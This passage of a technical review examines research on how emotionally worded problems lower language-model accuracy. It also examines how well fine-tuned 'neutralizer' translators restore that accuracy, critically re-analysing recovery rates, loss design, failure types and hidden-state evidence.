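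A correct fragment that the model had given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it had given 0.01 adds 4.6. The best way to predict the "18" in "18mph" is to copy it from the input, so the model learns to preserve facts as it learns to predict. But L_CE gives numbers no special weight, so a wrong speed is one wrong fragment among dozens, just like a wrong adjective. The loss also doesn't measure whether a solver can answer the rewritten problem, unlike the rewards used to train rewriters by reinforcement learning.

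The auxiliary loss, L_aux, uses a second model, an emotion classifier. This classifier is based on DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had already trained to sort text into seven classes, the six emotions and neutral. Dokme and colleagues added two layers to it. One compresses the model's summary of a text from 768 numbers to 100, and the other turns those 100 into a score for each class. They trained the new layers on 72,000 emotional word problems, then froze the whole classifier while training the translator.

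To compare the translator with the classifier, the researchers averaged the translator's internal activations over a text, which gives 4,096 numbers, and converted these to the classifier's format with one more trainable layer. They tried two forms of comparison:

- One uses the seven classes. Both models' scores become probabilities, s for the translator and t for the classifier, and the loss is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ / tᵢ), multiplied by a constant. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.
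- The other uses the 100-number layer. The loss is the mean squared error, (1/100) Σ (hᵢ − kᵢ)², where h and k are the translator's and the classifier's 100 numbers.

The 100 numbers carry more information than the seven classes. A wistful text and a despairing one may both count as almost certainly sad but can still differ in the 100-number layer.

### What λ does

λ sets how much L_aux counts relative to L_CE. At λ = 400, reducing L_aux by 0.01 is worth as much as reducing L_CE by 4. L_aux contains nothing about bars of chocolate or dollars, only about emotion, so at that weight the model can lower its loss by becoming sadder even if it gets nearly every word wrong.

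Dokme and colleagues added emotion to 100 GSM8K problems at several values of λ, using the 100-number comparison. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that passed an automatic check for keeping every number and quantity word, the percentages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid crowd workers judged mathematically equivalent to the original, and the workers' ratings of emotional intensity from 1 to 10. Both equivalence judgements cover only 20 rewrites per λ.

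| λ | Passed automatic check | Equivalent (Haiku) | Equivalent (workers) | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.7 | 100 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 97.3 | 100 | 100 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 97.7 | 90 | 98 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 100 | 98 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 66.5 | 10 | 83 | 6.7 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0 | 38 | 8.1 |

The researchers say that intensity rises steadily with λ, but in their table it stays flat up to λ = 1, dips at 4, and rises only at values where the mathematics has started to break down. λ has much less effect with the seven-class comparison, where 95.5 percent of rewrites passed the automatic check even at λ = 250.

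In one example, a company makes 5,000 chocolate bars a day and sells them for $2 each. The task is to calculate how much it earns in two weeks, which is $140,000. At λ = 400, the sad version no longer mentions the company or the price and contains only phrases such as "a boulder, an old heart, a solitary sorrowful sigh". At λ = 4, the sad version is fluent and keeps all the numbers, but the company "once" made 5,000 bars in one long day and spent two lonely weeks selling them, so the answer changes to $10,000.

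The table also casts doubt on the crowd workers' judgment, because they accepted 38 percent of the rewrites at λ = 400, where the automatic check passed almost none and Haiku accepted none. Dokme and colleagues cite votes by the same kind of worker as evidence that their translators preserve the mathematics. Majorities found every rewrite they checked equivalent, but this is weak evidence when such workers accept so many rewrites at λ = 400.

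For the dataset itself, the researchers kept λ low. One of their five versions has no auxiliary loss (λ = 0), and the other four use values between 0.02 and 0.5.

### Does the classifier help the neutralizer?

The auxiliary loss was designed to control how emotional a rewrite is. A neutralizer only has to remove emotion, so it may not need the classifier. Dokme and colleagues provide a partial test. They had each translator add emotion to a neutral problem and then remove it, and compared both results with the original using BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match.

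| Translator | Emotional version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, λ = 0 | .913 | .948 |
| Llama, four versions with L_aux | .906–.909 | .941–.945 |
| Qwen, λ = 0 | .917 | .942 |
| Qwen with L_aux | .924 | .946 |
| Mistral, λ = 0 | .916 | .881 |
| Mistral with L_aux | .923 | .896 |
| Untrained Llama, 8 billion parameters | .907 | .868 |
| Untrained Llama, 70 billion parameters | .909 | .875 |

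Llama produced its best neutral versions when trained without the classifier. Qwen scored slightly higher with the auxiliary loss and Mistral clearly higher, so the loss may help a translator that is otherwise poor at neutralizing. Apart from Mistral's, the differences are tiny, and retraining the same model might change its scores by as much. Someone building a neutralizer on Llama could probably leave out the classifier and λ and use ordinary fine-tuning on pairs.

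The Mistral translators' neutral versions were less similar to the original problems than their emotional versions were, even though they trained on the same pairs and with the same settings as the Llama and Qwen translators. Good training pairs are evidently not enough, and the choice of base model matters more here than the auxiliary loss.

BERTScore only roughly measures whether a neutral text keeps what a solver needs. For instance, dropping "each" from a problem barely lowers the score, even though a solver may need the word. Solvers' accuracy on the neutral texts would be a better test, but the dataset mixes all five Llama versions in about equal shares, so the main results can't show which one neutralizes best.

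### Using the neutralizer

To neutralize a text, the researchers gave the translator a one-line instruction, "Rewrite this text in a neutral tone", followed by the text. The instruction didn't have to name the text's emotion, which makes it practical for a filter, since users don't label their messages by emotion. The translator saw this exact sentence throughout training, and other phrasings can make its output much worse.

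Unlike the solvers, the translator samples its words, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. The researchers used 0.7 for adding emotion, where variety is useful, and 0.3 for neutralizing, where it mostly creates risk. A short program then checked each rewrite for three things:

- Every number is still there.
- Words such as "each", "per", "every", "twice" and "half" are still there.
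- The rewrite doesn't give away the solution.

If a rewrite failed, the translator retried at a temperature 30 percent lower, up to three attempts in all. For neutralizing, the temperatures were 0.3, 0.21 and about 0.15.

These checks cover individual words and numbers, so they can't detect a change in how those relate. Dokme and colleagues give the example of "3 apples per basket" becoming "3 baskets of apples". A similar error remains in the finished dataset. In the original problem, Courtney counts 48 people at a concert, which overstates the true number by 20 percent, so 40 people came. The joyful version says the true number was 20 percent lower than Courtney thought, which makes 38.4 people. The neutralizer received only the joyful version and repeated the mistake. All three versions contain both 48 and 20 percent, so a check of the numbers finds no difference.

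A rewrite can also keep every number but lose the question. One version written in a surprised tone describes a basket of 25 oranges, some of them bad, unripe or sour, and ends with "The rest, can you guess how many, are good?" The neutral version ends with "The rest are good." The neutralizer removed the question, "can you guess how many," as if it were part of the excited tone.

The check for leaked solutions is imperfect too. In an angry problem about 200 pounds of carrots, the narrator demands to know what happened to "the other 120 pounds", and 120 is the answer. The neutralizer rightly left that sentence out, but if the program had compared the neutral version with the angry one, it would have found a number missing and rejected a good rewrite. A filter in everyday use faces this problem because it has only the user's message to compare with. For example, it should remove the 3 in "I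 have asked you this 3 times already", but the same comparison would count that as a missing number.

TEMPER's neutral texts were also checked more thoroughly than a live filter's output could be. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the rewrites with the originals, and the researchers examined every case it flagged. They found changed mathematics in 2 to 3 percent of neutralizations and replaced the flagged pairs with another translator's versions. A company could automate some of this, but it could not have a person review a doubtful rewrite while the user waits, and it would have no original to compare the rewrite with. The safest fallback would be to send the solver the user's own words.

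### The 2025 translator

Reichman and colleagues used a simpler method to train their earlier translator, the one for sarcastic passages. They fine-tuned the same Llama model with LoRA, using only cross-entropy loss. Their data had 10,000 sentences, each in ten versions with different tones. For 90 percent of the training examples, they picked one version at random as the input and a version with a different emotion as the target. The instruction named both emotions. Neutral text was one of many possible targets, whereas almost half of TEMPER's training examples have a neutral problem as the target.

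In the remaining 10 percent, the target was the same as the input. Reichman and colleagues wanted the translator to preserve a text's tone when its emotion is unknown, and they expected these examples to make training more stable. TEMPER has similar unchanged pairs, but they make up only about 5 percent of its total.

A neutralizer receives calm questions as well as angry ones, so it should not harm text that is already neutral. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) tested this translator on ordinary Wikipedia passages in a later revision of their earlier paper, *Emotional RAG LLMs*. They report a 0.9 percent gain in the solvers' question answering, but that figure appears to compare neutralized passages against a baseline with a simpler prompt. When both conditions used the same prompt, three of the four solvers did 0.4 to 1.1 points worse after neutralization, and Llama-2-70B did 3.1 points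 better.

Reichman and colleagues divided the rewriting for the 2025 translator among five language models so that the training text would not reflect any one model's style. The mixture's word frequencies were closer to those of the original passages than any single model's were. TEMPER's training pairs all came from DeepSeek-V3, and its translators repeated stock phrases. Many of the problems rewritten to express surprise begin with "Hold onto your hats", and many of those rewritten to express disgust begin with "Ugh".

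In TEMPER, the same translator made each problem emotional and then neutralized it, so it only had to remove its own kind of anger or disgust. This probably made neutralizing easier than it would be in practice, because real users will express themselves in ways the translator has never produced.

Reichman and colleagues tested their translator on Reddit comments written by people. Crowd workers rated its neutral versions 3.85 out of 5 for tone and 4.3 for realism. One sarcastic comment read, "how dare you lie about Glorious Best Buy, that computer is only $1999.99". The translator rewrote this as a statement that "the Glorious Best Buy computer" costs $1999.99. It kept the price and the mocking "Glorious" but dropped the accusation of lying, so a solver could still find the price but not what the writer was objecting to.

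### Models without this training

A developer could skip the training and ask an existing model to rewrite the text. The 2025 experiments tested this option by comparing the trained translator with the same Llama model before fine-tuning. Each model neutralized sarcastic passages from three datasets, and four solvers answered questions about the rewritten passages. The solvers scored higher with the trained translator's passages in all twelve comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points, or about 1 point on average.

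The gap was wider for arithmetic. Dokme and colleagues asked untrained Llama models to add emotion to problems and checked whether the rewrites kept all the numbers and quantity words. The 8-billion-parameter model kept them in 73 percent of its rewrites and the 70-billion-parameter model in 85 percent, compared with 98 to 99 percent for the trained Llama translators. In one problem, a class has 30 boys, three times as many girls as boys, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. Both untrained models dropped the nongendered children, which changes the total from 123 to 120. The smaller model also added remarks such as "I don't even want to know", and the larger one added a note about which words to use.

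Some of these failures look like formatting problems that a better prompt might fix. DeepSeek-V3's low error rate with a prompt alone also suggests that stronger models need less help. For a developer who can afford to run a model of that size on every question, the main reason to train a neutralizer is that an 8-billion-parameter model is cheaper and can run locally.

Dokme and colleagues got the worst results from an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on the emotional passages from their earlier work, which contain no arithmetic problems. It kept all the numbers and quantity words in only 50 percent of its rewrites, far fewer than the same model without fine-tuning. Given the problem about the class, it worked out the answer instead of rewriting the question. Training it to change the tone of encyclopedia passages had apparently made it worse at preserving arithmetic. A neutralizer trained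 only on word problems could have similar trouble with a legal complaint or a medical history.

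## How much of the lost accuracy comes back?

After neutralization, the solvers in TEMPER correctly answered 4,488 of 6,388 broken problems, a recovery rate of 70.3 percent. The rate was 81 percent on MultiArith, 70 percent on ARC-Challenge and 66 percent on GSM8K. The totals count each combination of solver, problem and emotion separately, so a problem that five solvers answer correctly in its original wording but get wrong in both its sad and fearful versions counts as ten broken problems.

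| Emotion | Broken | Recovered | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 1,393 | 1,042 | 75 |
| Sadness | 1,046 | 756 | 72 |
| Fear | 1,218 | 867 | 71 |
| Anger | 958 | 662 | 69 |
| Surprise | 902 | 607 | 67 |
| Joy | 871 | 554 | 64 |

Disgust lowered accuracy the most and had the highest recovery rate, while joy lowered it the least and had the lowest. Joy's recovery rate was probably low because emotion caused a smaller share of its failures, not because mildly cheerful text is hard to restore.

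### Problems that break by chance

A solver's answer to a hard problem can change with almost any rewording. Suppose a solver gets a certain kind of problem right in 7 of every 10 wordings, whatever their tone. It will get some of these problems right in the original version and wrong in the emotional one, and these count as broken. The neutral version is one more wording, so the solver gets 7 in 10 of the broken problems right. The recovery rate is then 70 percent, even though tone made no difference and accuracy is 70 percent on all three versions.

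TEMPER's solvers really are less accurate on the emotional versions, but chance probably accounts for a good part of the 6,388 answers that went from right to wrong. The published accuracies imply that the eighteen solvers together gave about 3,570 fewer correct answers on the emotional versions without chain-of-thought prompting, and about 2,890 fewer with it. (Dokme and colleagues don't say which runs the recovery rate comes from.) For the net loss to be that small, emotional wording must also have turned about 2,800 to 3,500 wrong answers right, or roughly one for every two it turned wrong.

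Without chain-of-thought prompting, joyful wording reduced the number of correct answers by only about 280 overall. If the 871 problems it broke come from those runs, it also fixed about 590 others. The solver therefore probably answers many of the 871 inconsistently, and it may well get the neutral versions wrong too. Disgust seems to break more problems that the solver otherwise answers reliably, so removing it helps more often.

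On the problems that the recovery rate leaves out, the solvers lost more correct answers after neutralization than they gained. They regained 4,488 broken problems, but their total of correct answers rose by only about 3,060 without chain-of-thought prompting, or 2,360 with it. Some of the lost answers had been correct by luck. Others were lost because the neutralizer damaged the problem, as when it dropped the question about the good oranges.

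The counts of 4,488 and 6,388 overstate the filter's benefit and the damage, respectively. Net recovery compares the smaller net counts instead. Across all eighteen solvers, it is about 86 percent without chain-of-thought prompting and 82 percent with it, both above the headline 70 percent. But these percentages mostly describe the weaker solvers, which lose the most answers and so dominate the total.

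### Net recovery by benchmark

For the twelve open-source solvers on GSM8K, without chain-of-thought prompting, the calculation is

(77.4 − 73.5) / (78.6 − 73.5) = 3.9 / 5.1 ≈ 76 percent

For the six frontier solvers on the same problems, it is

(95.0 − 94.2) / (96.5 − 94.2) = 0.8 / 2.3 ≈ 35 percent

The table gives the same calculation for every benchmark. The points lost and regained are for runs without chain-of-thought prompting, and the last column gives the net recovery, in percent, for runs with it.

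| Benchmark | Solvers | Points lost | Points regained | Net recovery (%) | With chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12 open-source | 5.1 | 3.9 | 76 | 69 |
| GSM8K | 6 frontier | 2.3 | 0.8 | 35 | 21 |
| MultiArith | 12 open-source | 2.9 | 4.1 | 141 | 127 |
| MultiArith | 6 frontier | 1.1 | 0.9 | 82 | 85 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 open-source | 6.2 | 5.0 | 81 | 105 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6 frontier | 2.1 | 1.7 | 81 | 82 |

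Net recovery can exceed 100 percent because a solver may do better on the neutral version than on the original. Without chain-of-thought prompting, Mistral-7B got 52.0 percent of the original MultiArith problems right, 53.5 percent of the emotional versions and 61.3 percent of the neutral ones. Emotional wording had not lowered its accuracy, so there was no loss to recover. It also scored 59.3 percent on the plain paraphrases, which suggests that almost any rewording of these problems helps it. Qwen-2.5-7B also did slightly better on the emotional versions than on the originals. Without these two solvers, net recovery for the open-source solvers falls from 141 percent to 99 percent.

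The filter does worst on GSM8K, the harder of the two arithmetic benchmarks. On emotional versions of GSM8K problems, neutralization lowered the open-source solvers' error rate from 26.5 to 22.6 percent and the frontier solvers' from 5.8 to 5.0 percent. It removed about one wrong answer in seven in both groups, a measure that may matter more than net recovery to someone deciding whether to install a filter.

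### Stronger solvers recover less on GSM8K

The gap between open-source and frontier solvers on GSM8K fits a wider pattern, since net recovery is also lower for larger open-source solvers than for smaller ones.

| Solvers | Net recovery on GSM8K (%) | With chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 open-source, 1 to 9 billion parameters | 83 | 83 |
| 4 open-source, 24 to 72 billion parameters | 54 | 33 |
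| 6 frontier | 35 | 21 |

Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest solver, raises the figures in the first row because it did better on the neutral versions than on the originals. Without it, the small solvers' figures are 77 and 66 percent, still well above those for the larger solvers.

GPT-4o-mini also raises the figures in the frontier row. It had the lowest original accuracy of the six solvers, and it accounts for about half of the group's gain on GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting and 70 percent with it. The other five recovered 23 percent of their lost accuracy without chain-of-thought prompting and only 7 percent with it. GPT-5.4 scored 95.8 percent on both the emotional and the neutral versions without chain-of-thought prompting, and fell from 96.0 to 95.7 percent with it.

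Faulty texts may explain part of this. For example, the neutral version of the fearful drill problem still has the rows "divided among 5 different Schools", so a careful solver's answer of 56 counts as a failure to recover. The frontier solvers scored an average of 1.5 points lower on the neutral GSM8K versions than on the originals. That is about 36 of the 2,400 texts, so a small number of such faults could produce the gap.

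### How noisy are these figures?

The differences between frontier solvers are small. On GSM8K, their average gain of 0.8 points equals about 19 of 2,400 texts per solver. On MultiArith, their gain of 0.9 points equals about 16 of 1,800. Dokme and colleagues give confidence intervals for the accuracy lost to emotional wording, but not for the accuracy restored by neutralization.

Net recovery is very uncertain when both the loss and the gain are small, because it divides one by the other. With chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.0 points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 3.5, and regained 0.2. Even if the gain were exact, its net recovery could be anywhere from 6 to 40 percent. On ARC-Challenge without chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5.4 lost about 4 answers out of 1,200 and regained about 8, for a net recovery of more than 200 percent. The low frontier recovery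 on GSM8K is a little more trustworthy than either solver's figure because all six solvers stayed below their original accuracy with both instructions, although they all read the same neutral texts, so their results are not fully independent.

Dokme and colleagues' figures for net recovery also vary between tables. For eight solvers using chain-of-thought prompting, they report net recovery over the whole dataset ranging from 44 percent for DeepSeek-V3 to 125 percent for Gemma-2-9B. They give 83 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B and 64 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but their main results, with each benchmark weighted by its size, imply about 65 and 77 percent, which reverses the order. The losses differ too, with Qwen-2.5-7B losing 2.2 points in one table and 3.8 in the other. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy, so a single solver's net recovery is best treated as uncertain by 15 or 20 percentage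 points.

In a third set of runs, the researchers showed the twelve open-source solvers several worked examples before each question (few-shot prompting). Net recovery was 71 percent on GSM8K and 88 percent on ARC-Challenge, close to the results without examples, but only 27 percent on MultiArith.

Two solvers caused that low figure. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 31.4 percent on the emotional versions to 21.4 on the neutral ones, and Mistral-Small-24B fell from 88.2 to 73.6. The neutral texts are unlikely to be the cause, because Mistral-Small scored more than 97 percent on the same texts with the other two instructions. It may have had trouble with the format of the worked examples. Without these two solvers, net recovery on MultiArith is 100 percent.

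### Neutralizers built on Qwen and Mistral

All the results so far come from neutralizers built on Llama. To test the Qwen and Mistral ones, Dokme and colleagues took 50 problems from each benchmark, produced emotional and neutral versions with each translator, and gave them to the twelve open-source solvers. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Neutralizer | Prompting | Original | Emotional | Neutral | Net recovery (%) |
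|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Answer only | 80.6 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 95 |
| Qwen | Chain-of-thought | 85.4 | 80.7 | 83.5 | 60 |
| Mistral | Answer only | 80.1 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 32 |
| Mistral | Chain-of-thought | 84.7 | 81.3 | 81.0 | −9 |

The Llama neutralizers' net recovery for the same twelve solvers averaged 92 percent across the three benchmarks without chain-of-thought prompting and 95 percent with it. The Qwen neutralizer roughly matches one of these figures and falls well short of the other.

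The Mistral neutralizer hardly helps. With chain-of-thought prompting, six of the twelve solvers did worse on its neutral versions than on the emotional ones. Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, dropped from 86.3 to 81.0 percent. Without chain-of-thought prompting, the average gain was 1.1 points, but Llama-3.2-1B gained 13 points and the other eleven solvers averaged no change.

These results would probably be worse in ordinary use. Before testing the solvers, the researchers compared each rewrite with the original problem and discarded the pair if the mathematics had changed. This removed 13 percent of the Qwen pairs and 41 percent of the Mistral pairs. A live filter couldn't make this check, so some faulty rewrites would reach the solver.

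The samples are small, with 779 pairs left for Qwen and 532 for Mistral, and each neutralizer had its own set of texts. Still, these results, like the BERTScore results, indicate that the choice of base model matters, so a developer who builds a neutralizer on a different base model would have to measure its effect on solvers again.

### Does it work on messages that people wrote?

Because each translator neutralized only its own emotional rewrites, recovery on people's own emotional messages remains untested.

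Dokme and colleagues could have run a partial test on the emotional problems that DeepSeek-V3 wrote directly, since their neutralizers had not produced those texts. They report how much accuracy falls on these problems but not how much neutralization restores. The test would still have been fairly easy, because DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the emotional half of the neutralizers' training pairs.

The closest evidence from real users is about style rather than emotion. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) studied messages to customer-service systems at Amazon and found that people write less politely and less grammatically to a chatbot than to a human agent, as in "paris next month. flights hotels?" This could be a problem for a model trained only on messages to human agents. Zhang and Yu trained such a model, based on Mistral-7B, to classify customers' messages by intent, using a fixed list, and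 tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

They then put a filter in front of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each message from 1 to 5 for grammar, politeness and variety of vocabulary. If any score was 2 or lower, Claude rewrote the message in a style typical of messages to human agents, with instructions to preserve its meaning.

Accuracy was 1.9 percent lower with the filter than without it. Zhang and Yu suggest that the rewriting obscured subtle clues to what the customer wanted. The drop is small, at most 26 of the 1,357 messages, and could be due to chance. Zhang and Yu publish only relative changes for privacy reasons, so readers can't work out the exact number.

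This experiment tested the same arrangement on messages that people really sent, and the filter recovered none of the lost accuracy. That doesn't show that a neutralizer would fail on angry messages. The filter made terse messages fuller and more polite, which risks adding things the customer never said, whereas a neutralizer mostly takes words out. Claude also worked from a prompt, without training for the task, and the solver had to recognize an intent rather than solve a problem.

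### Sarcastic passages

Heck's group had already measured recovery in its 2025 experiments with sarcastic passages. Reichman and colleagues used questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, and gave each solver ten passages per question. The solvers also had the group's two earlier remedies, the instruction about connotations and the sarcasm labels, so the results show what neutralization adds to them.

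They tested three sets of passages:

- In the first, every passage was sarcastic but factually accurate.
- In the second, 40 percent of the passages were sarcastic, and half of those were also false. The researchers placed the false passages ahead of the correct ones.
- In the third, they added false sarcastic passages to the collection and let the search engine decide which ones the solver saw.

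The table shows how many percentage points each solver gained or lost when the trained neutralizer rewrote the passages.

| Solver | All accurate | False passages placed first | False passages found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +3.8 | −3.1 | −1.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | +5.9 | +4.5 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | +1.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Average | +2.8 | +0.35 | +0.08 |

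In their text, Reichman and colleagues give the average for the second set as −0.35, but the four results in their table average +0.35, so the minus sign appears to be a mistake. The sign makes little difference to their conclusion that neutralization helps with accurate passages and leaves accuracy almost unchanged when some of the sarcastic passages are false.

The results vary widely by model, though. Most of the gain on accurate passages went to the two Llama-2 models. On the two sets with false passages, Llama-2-70B gained about 4 points, while the other three solvers lost an average of 1.0 points on one set and 1.2 on the other. Neutral wording doesn't correct a false passage, and the researchers suggest that it also removes a hint that sometimes leads the solver to distrust the passage.

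Even on accurate passages, only part of the gain is recovered accuracy. Sarcasm had lowered the four solvers' average accuracy by 1.4 points, and neutralization raised it by twice as much. Llama-2-70B lost 1.2 points to sarcasm and then gained 5.9 from neutralization. About half of that gain seems to come from the rewriting itself, since neutralizing ordinary passages without sarcasm also raised this solver's accuracy by 3.1 points. The other three solvers, which gained 1.7 points on average, are a better guide to the effect of removing sarcasm.

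Fine-tuning the neutralizer accounts for only part of the benefit. On the accurate passages, the fine-tuned Llama model raised the four solvers' accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, while the same model without fine-tuning raised it by 1.8.

In the revised version of *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman and colleagues keep the Llama-2 results but replace the two Qwen solvers with Mistral-8B and Mistral-Large. Accurate sarcastic passages had lowered the Mistral models' accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, and neutralizing the passages lowered it by a further 0.8 to 0.9 points. Across all six solvers, the average gain on accurate passages is 1.6 points, down from 2.8 in the earlier version.

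## Why do models do better on the neutral version?

There are three plausible explanations, and more than one may be right:

- Emotional wording distracts the solver from the facts, and the neutralizer removes the distraction.
- The neutralizer makes the problem simpler or clearer.
- Any new wording turns some wrong answers right by chance.

Distraction, simplification, and chance would each produce different results. If distraction is the cause, solvers should overlook facts more often in emotional text than in plain text, and neutralizing a plain problem should not improve accuracy. If the neutralizer simplifies problems, it should help with plain ones too, and solvers should sometimes do better on the neutral version than on the original. If chance is the cause, a second emotional rewrite should restore correct answers on about as many problems as a neutral rewrite does.

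### Overlooked numbers

Dokme and colleagues looked for signs of distraction in the solvers' written reasoning. They collected 1,866 cases in which one of four small solvers, using chain-of-thought prompting, solved an original arithmetic problem but failed on an emotional version. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted these failures into three types, with a fourth group for the rest:

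- Overlooked facts ("attention competition"): the solver misses a number or condition amid the emotional language. For example, it calculates a one-way trip instead of a round trip.
- Misread conditions ("constraint degradation"): the solver weakens or reinterprets a condition, such as the meaning of "each".
- Stopping early ("premature completion"): the solver gives an answer before it has finished the calculation.

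In one GSM8K problem, someone buys 3 large bags of M&M's weighing 10 ounces each, with 30 sweets to the ounce, and repacks them into small bags of 10. The correct answer is 90 small bags. In the version reworded to sound surprised, he "snagged 3 gigantic bags", each "a whopping 10 ounces". Llama-3.1-8B counted the sweets from only one large bag and answered 30. The number 3 was still in the text, so the model failed to use it.

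The table shows the percentage of failures of each type, for the emotional versions and for three comparison groups.

| Failure type | Original | Paraphrase | Neutral | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked facts | 4.5 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 30.0 |
| Misread conditions | 37.7 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 49.0 |
| Stopping early | 6.7 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| Other | 51.0 | 22.1 | 16.0 | 12.4 |

Models misread conditions about as often after neutral rewording as after emotional rewording, and they stop early somewhat more often after neutral rewording. Dokme and colleagues conclude that overlooking facts is the only one of these errors specific to emotion, noting that it is 6.7 times as common on emotional versions as on originals.

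That comparison exaggerates the difference. The failures on emotional versions all come from problems that the solver could solve in their original wording, while the failures on the originals come from problems that it couldn't. The paraphrases are a better comparison, and overlooked facts are only about twice as common in the emotional failures as in the paraphrase failures. The definition of this failure type also mentions emotional language, so if Claude could see the wording of each problem, it may have chosen the label more readily for emotional ones.

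Many of the 1,866 failures probably have little to do with emotion. The published accuracies imply that emotional wording reduced these four solvers' combined correct answers on the two arithmetic benchmarks by a net total of only about 570. If both figures come from the same runs, emotional wording must also have turned about 1,300 wrong answers into right ones.

If rewording alone caused about 1,300 of the failures, and these had the same mix of types as the failures on paraphrases, about 180 of them would be overlooked facts. Since there were about 560 overlooked facts in all, the other 380 would make up roughly two-thirds of the remaining 570 failures. This crude estimate suggests that overlooked facts may be the main way emotional wording does harm, even though they make up less than a third of all failures.

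The results for disgust fit this too. Disgust lowers accuracy the most, and overlooked facts account for 40 percent of the failures on disgust versions, compared with 22 to 32 percent for the other emotions. But fear lowers accuracy the second most, and its share of failures from overlooked facts doesn't stand out.

### Changes inside the solver

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Dokme and colleagues took the hidden states from the last layer of the same four solvers and averaged them over each text. This gave them one list per text, and they compared the list for each rewrite with the list for the original problem using cosine distance:

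d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaged over the four solvers, it was .036 for the paraphrases, .069 for the neutral versions and between .186 and .262 for the emotional ones. The next table lists the distance for each emotion and how much accuracy all eighteen solvers lost.

| Emotion | Distance from original | Accuracy lost (points) |
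|---|---|---|
| Fear | .262 | 5.2 |
| Disgust | .260 | 6.4 |
| Surprise | .215 | 2.4 |
| Joy | .207 | 1.9 |
| Sadness | .190 | 4.1 |
| Anger | .186 | 2.6 |

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The probe classified each text as original, emotional, neutral or a paraphrase. Its F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier finds every text of a given type and labels no other texts as that type, was .998 for emotional texts. It was only .722 for originals, because the probe often confused them with neutral versions.

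Dokme and colleagues describe these results as consistent with "representational interference", meaning that emotion disturbs the solver's internal representation of the problem. The neutralizer moves that representation back towards the original. But this evidence is correlational, and there are several reasons to doubt that the distance between the representations explains the wrong answers.

The simplest explanation is that emotional texts contain emotional words. Since the researchers averaged over the whole text, adding "Ugh" and "revolting" would shift the average even if the solver handled the arithmetic perfectly. A probe could do well just by detecting the translators' stock phrases.

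Except for fear and disgust, the distances also predict accuracy poorly. Surprise and joy move the hidden states further than sadness and anger do, but they reduce accuracy less. The neutral versions are about twice as far from the originals as the paraphrases, yet the open-source solvers did almost equally well on both in GSM8K.

The archaic rewrites would make a good test because they didn't lower accuracy. If their hidden states also lie far from those of the originals, distance alone can't explain why other rewrites lower accuracy. The published analysis doesn't include the archaic rewrites.

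To show that the hidden states affect the answers, researchers would have to change those states and see whether the answers change. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that an accurate probe shows that information about emotion is present, but not whether changing that information would affect what the model writes.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) includes the right kind of experiment, but its task is classifying tweets as positive or negative. The experiment removes the component of the hidden states that carries emotion and measures how much accuracy drops. As a control, it removes a component of matched size in random directions. An equivalent test for TEMPER would remove the emotional component while a solver reads an angrily worded problem. If the solver then got the problem right, and removing a random component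 didn't help, interference would be a much better explanation.

### Attention to emotional passages

Attention controls how much each word in a language model's input draws on the others, so it is a natural place to look for distraction. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B as the model answered factual questions about passages from old books. Accuracy was 48 percent on neutral passages and 31 to 39 percent across eight groups of passages that each had a different dominant tone.

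A classifier given only the model's attention patterns could identify a passage's tone with 86 percent accuracy. A second classifier, given the same patterns, predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best single predictor of a correct answer was narrower attention from the words containing the answer.

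This result agrees with the distraction explanation, but it is also correlational. The passages came from different books and had different questions, and the neutral ones averaged 177 words, compared with 44 to 77 for the other groups. Any of these differences could affect both attention and accuracy. The result isn't independent evidence either, since Reichman and Heck worked on both this paper and TEMPER.

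The ranking of emotions also differs from TEMPER's. Of the six emotions the two studies share, accuracy here was highest for disgust and lowest for anger. In TEMPER, disgust lowers accuracy the most and anger has a fairly mild effect. If each emotion disturbed attention in its own way regardless of the task, the rankings should be more alike.

Reichman and colleagues also trained models on several emotional versions of each passage, with a penalty when the hidden states differed in anything besides emotion. For models trained on Natural Questions, the penalty raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, compared with training on the same versions without it. But it also improved results on the ordinary, neutral Natural Questions passages in 9 of 12 cases, so the gain may come from better training in general rather than from less interference by emotion.

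### Is the neutral version easier than the original?

In 27 of TEMPER's 108 comparisons, solvers did better on the neutral version than on the original. Removing a distraction can't explain this, because the original had no emotional wording.

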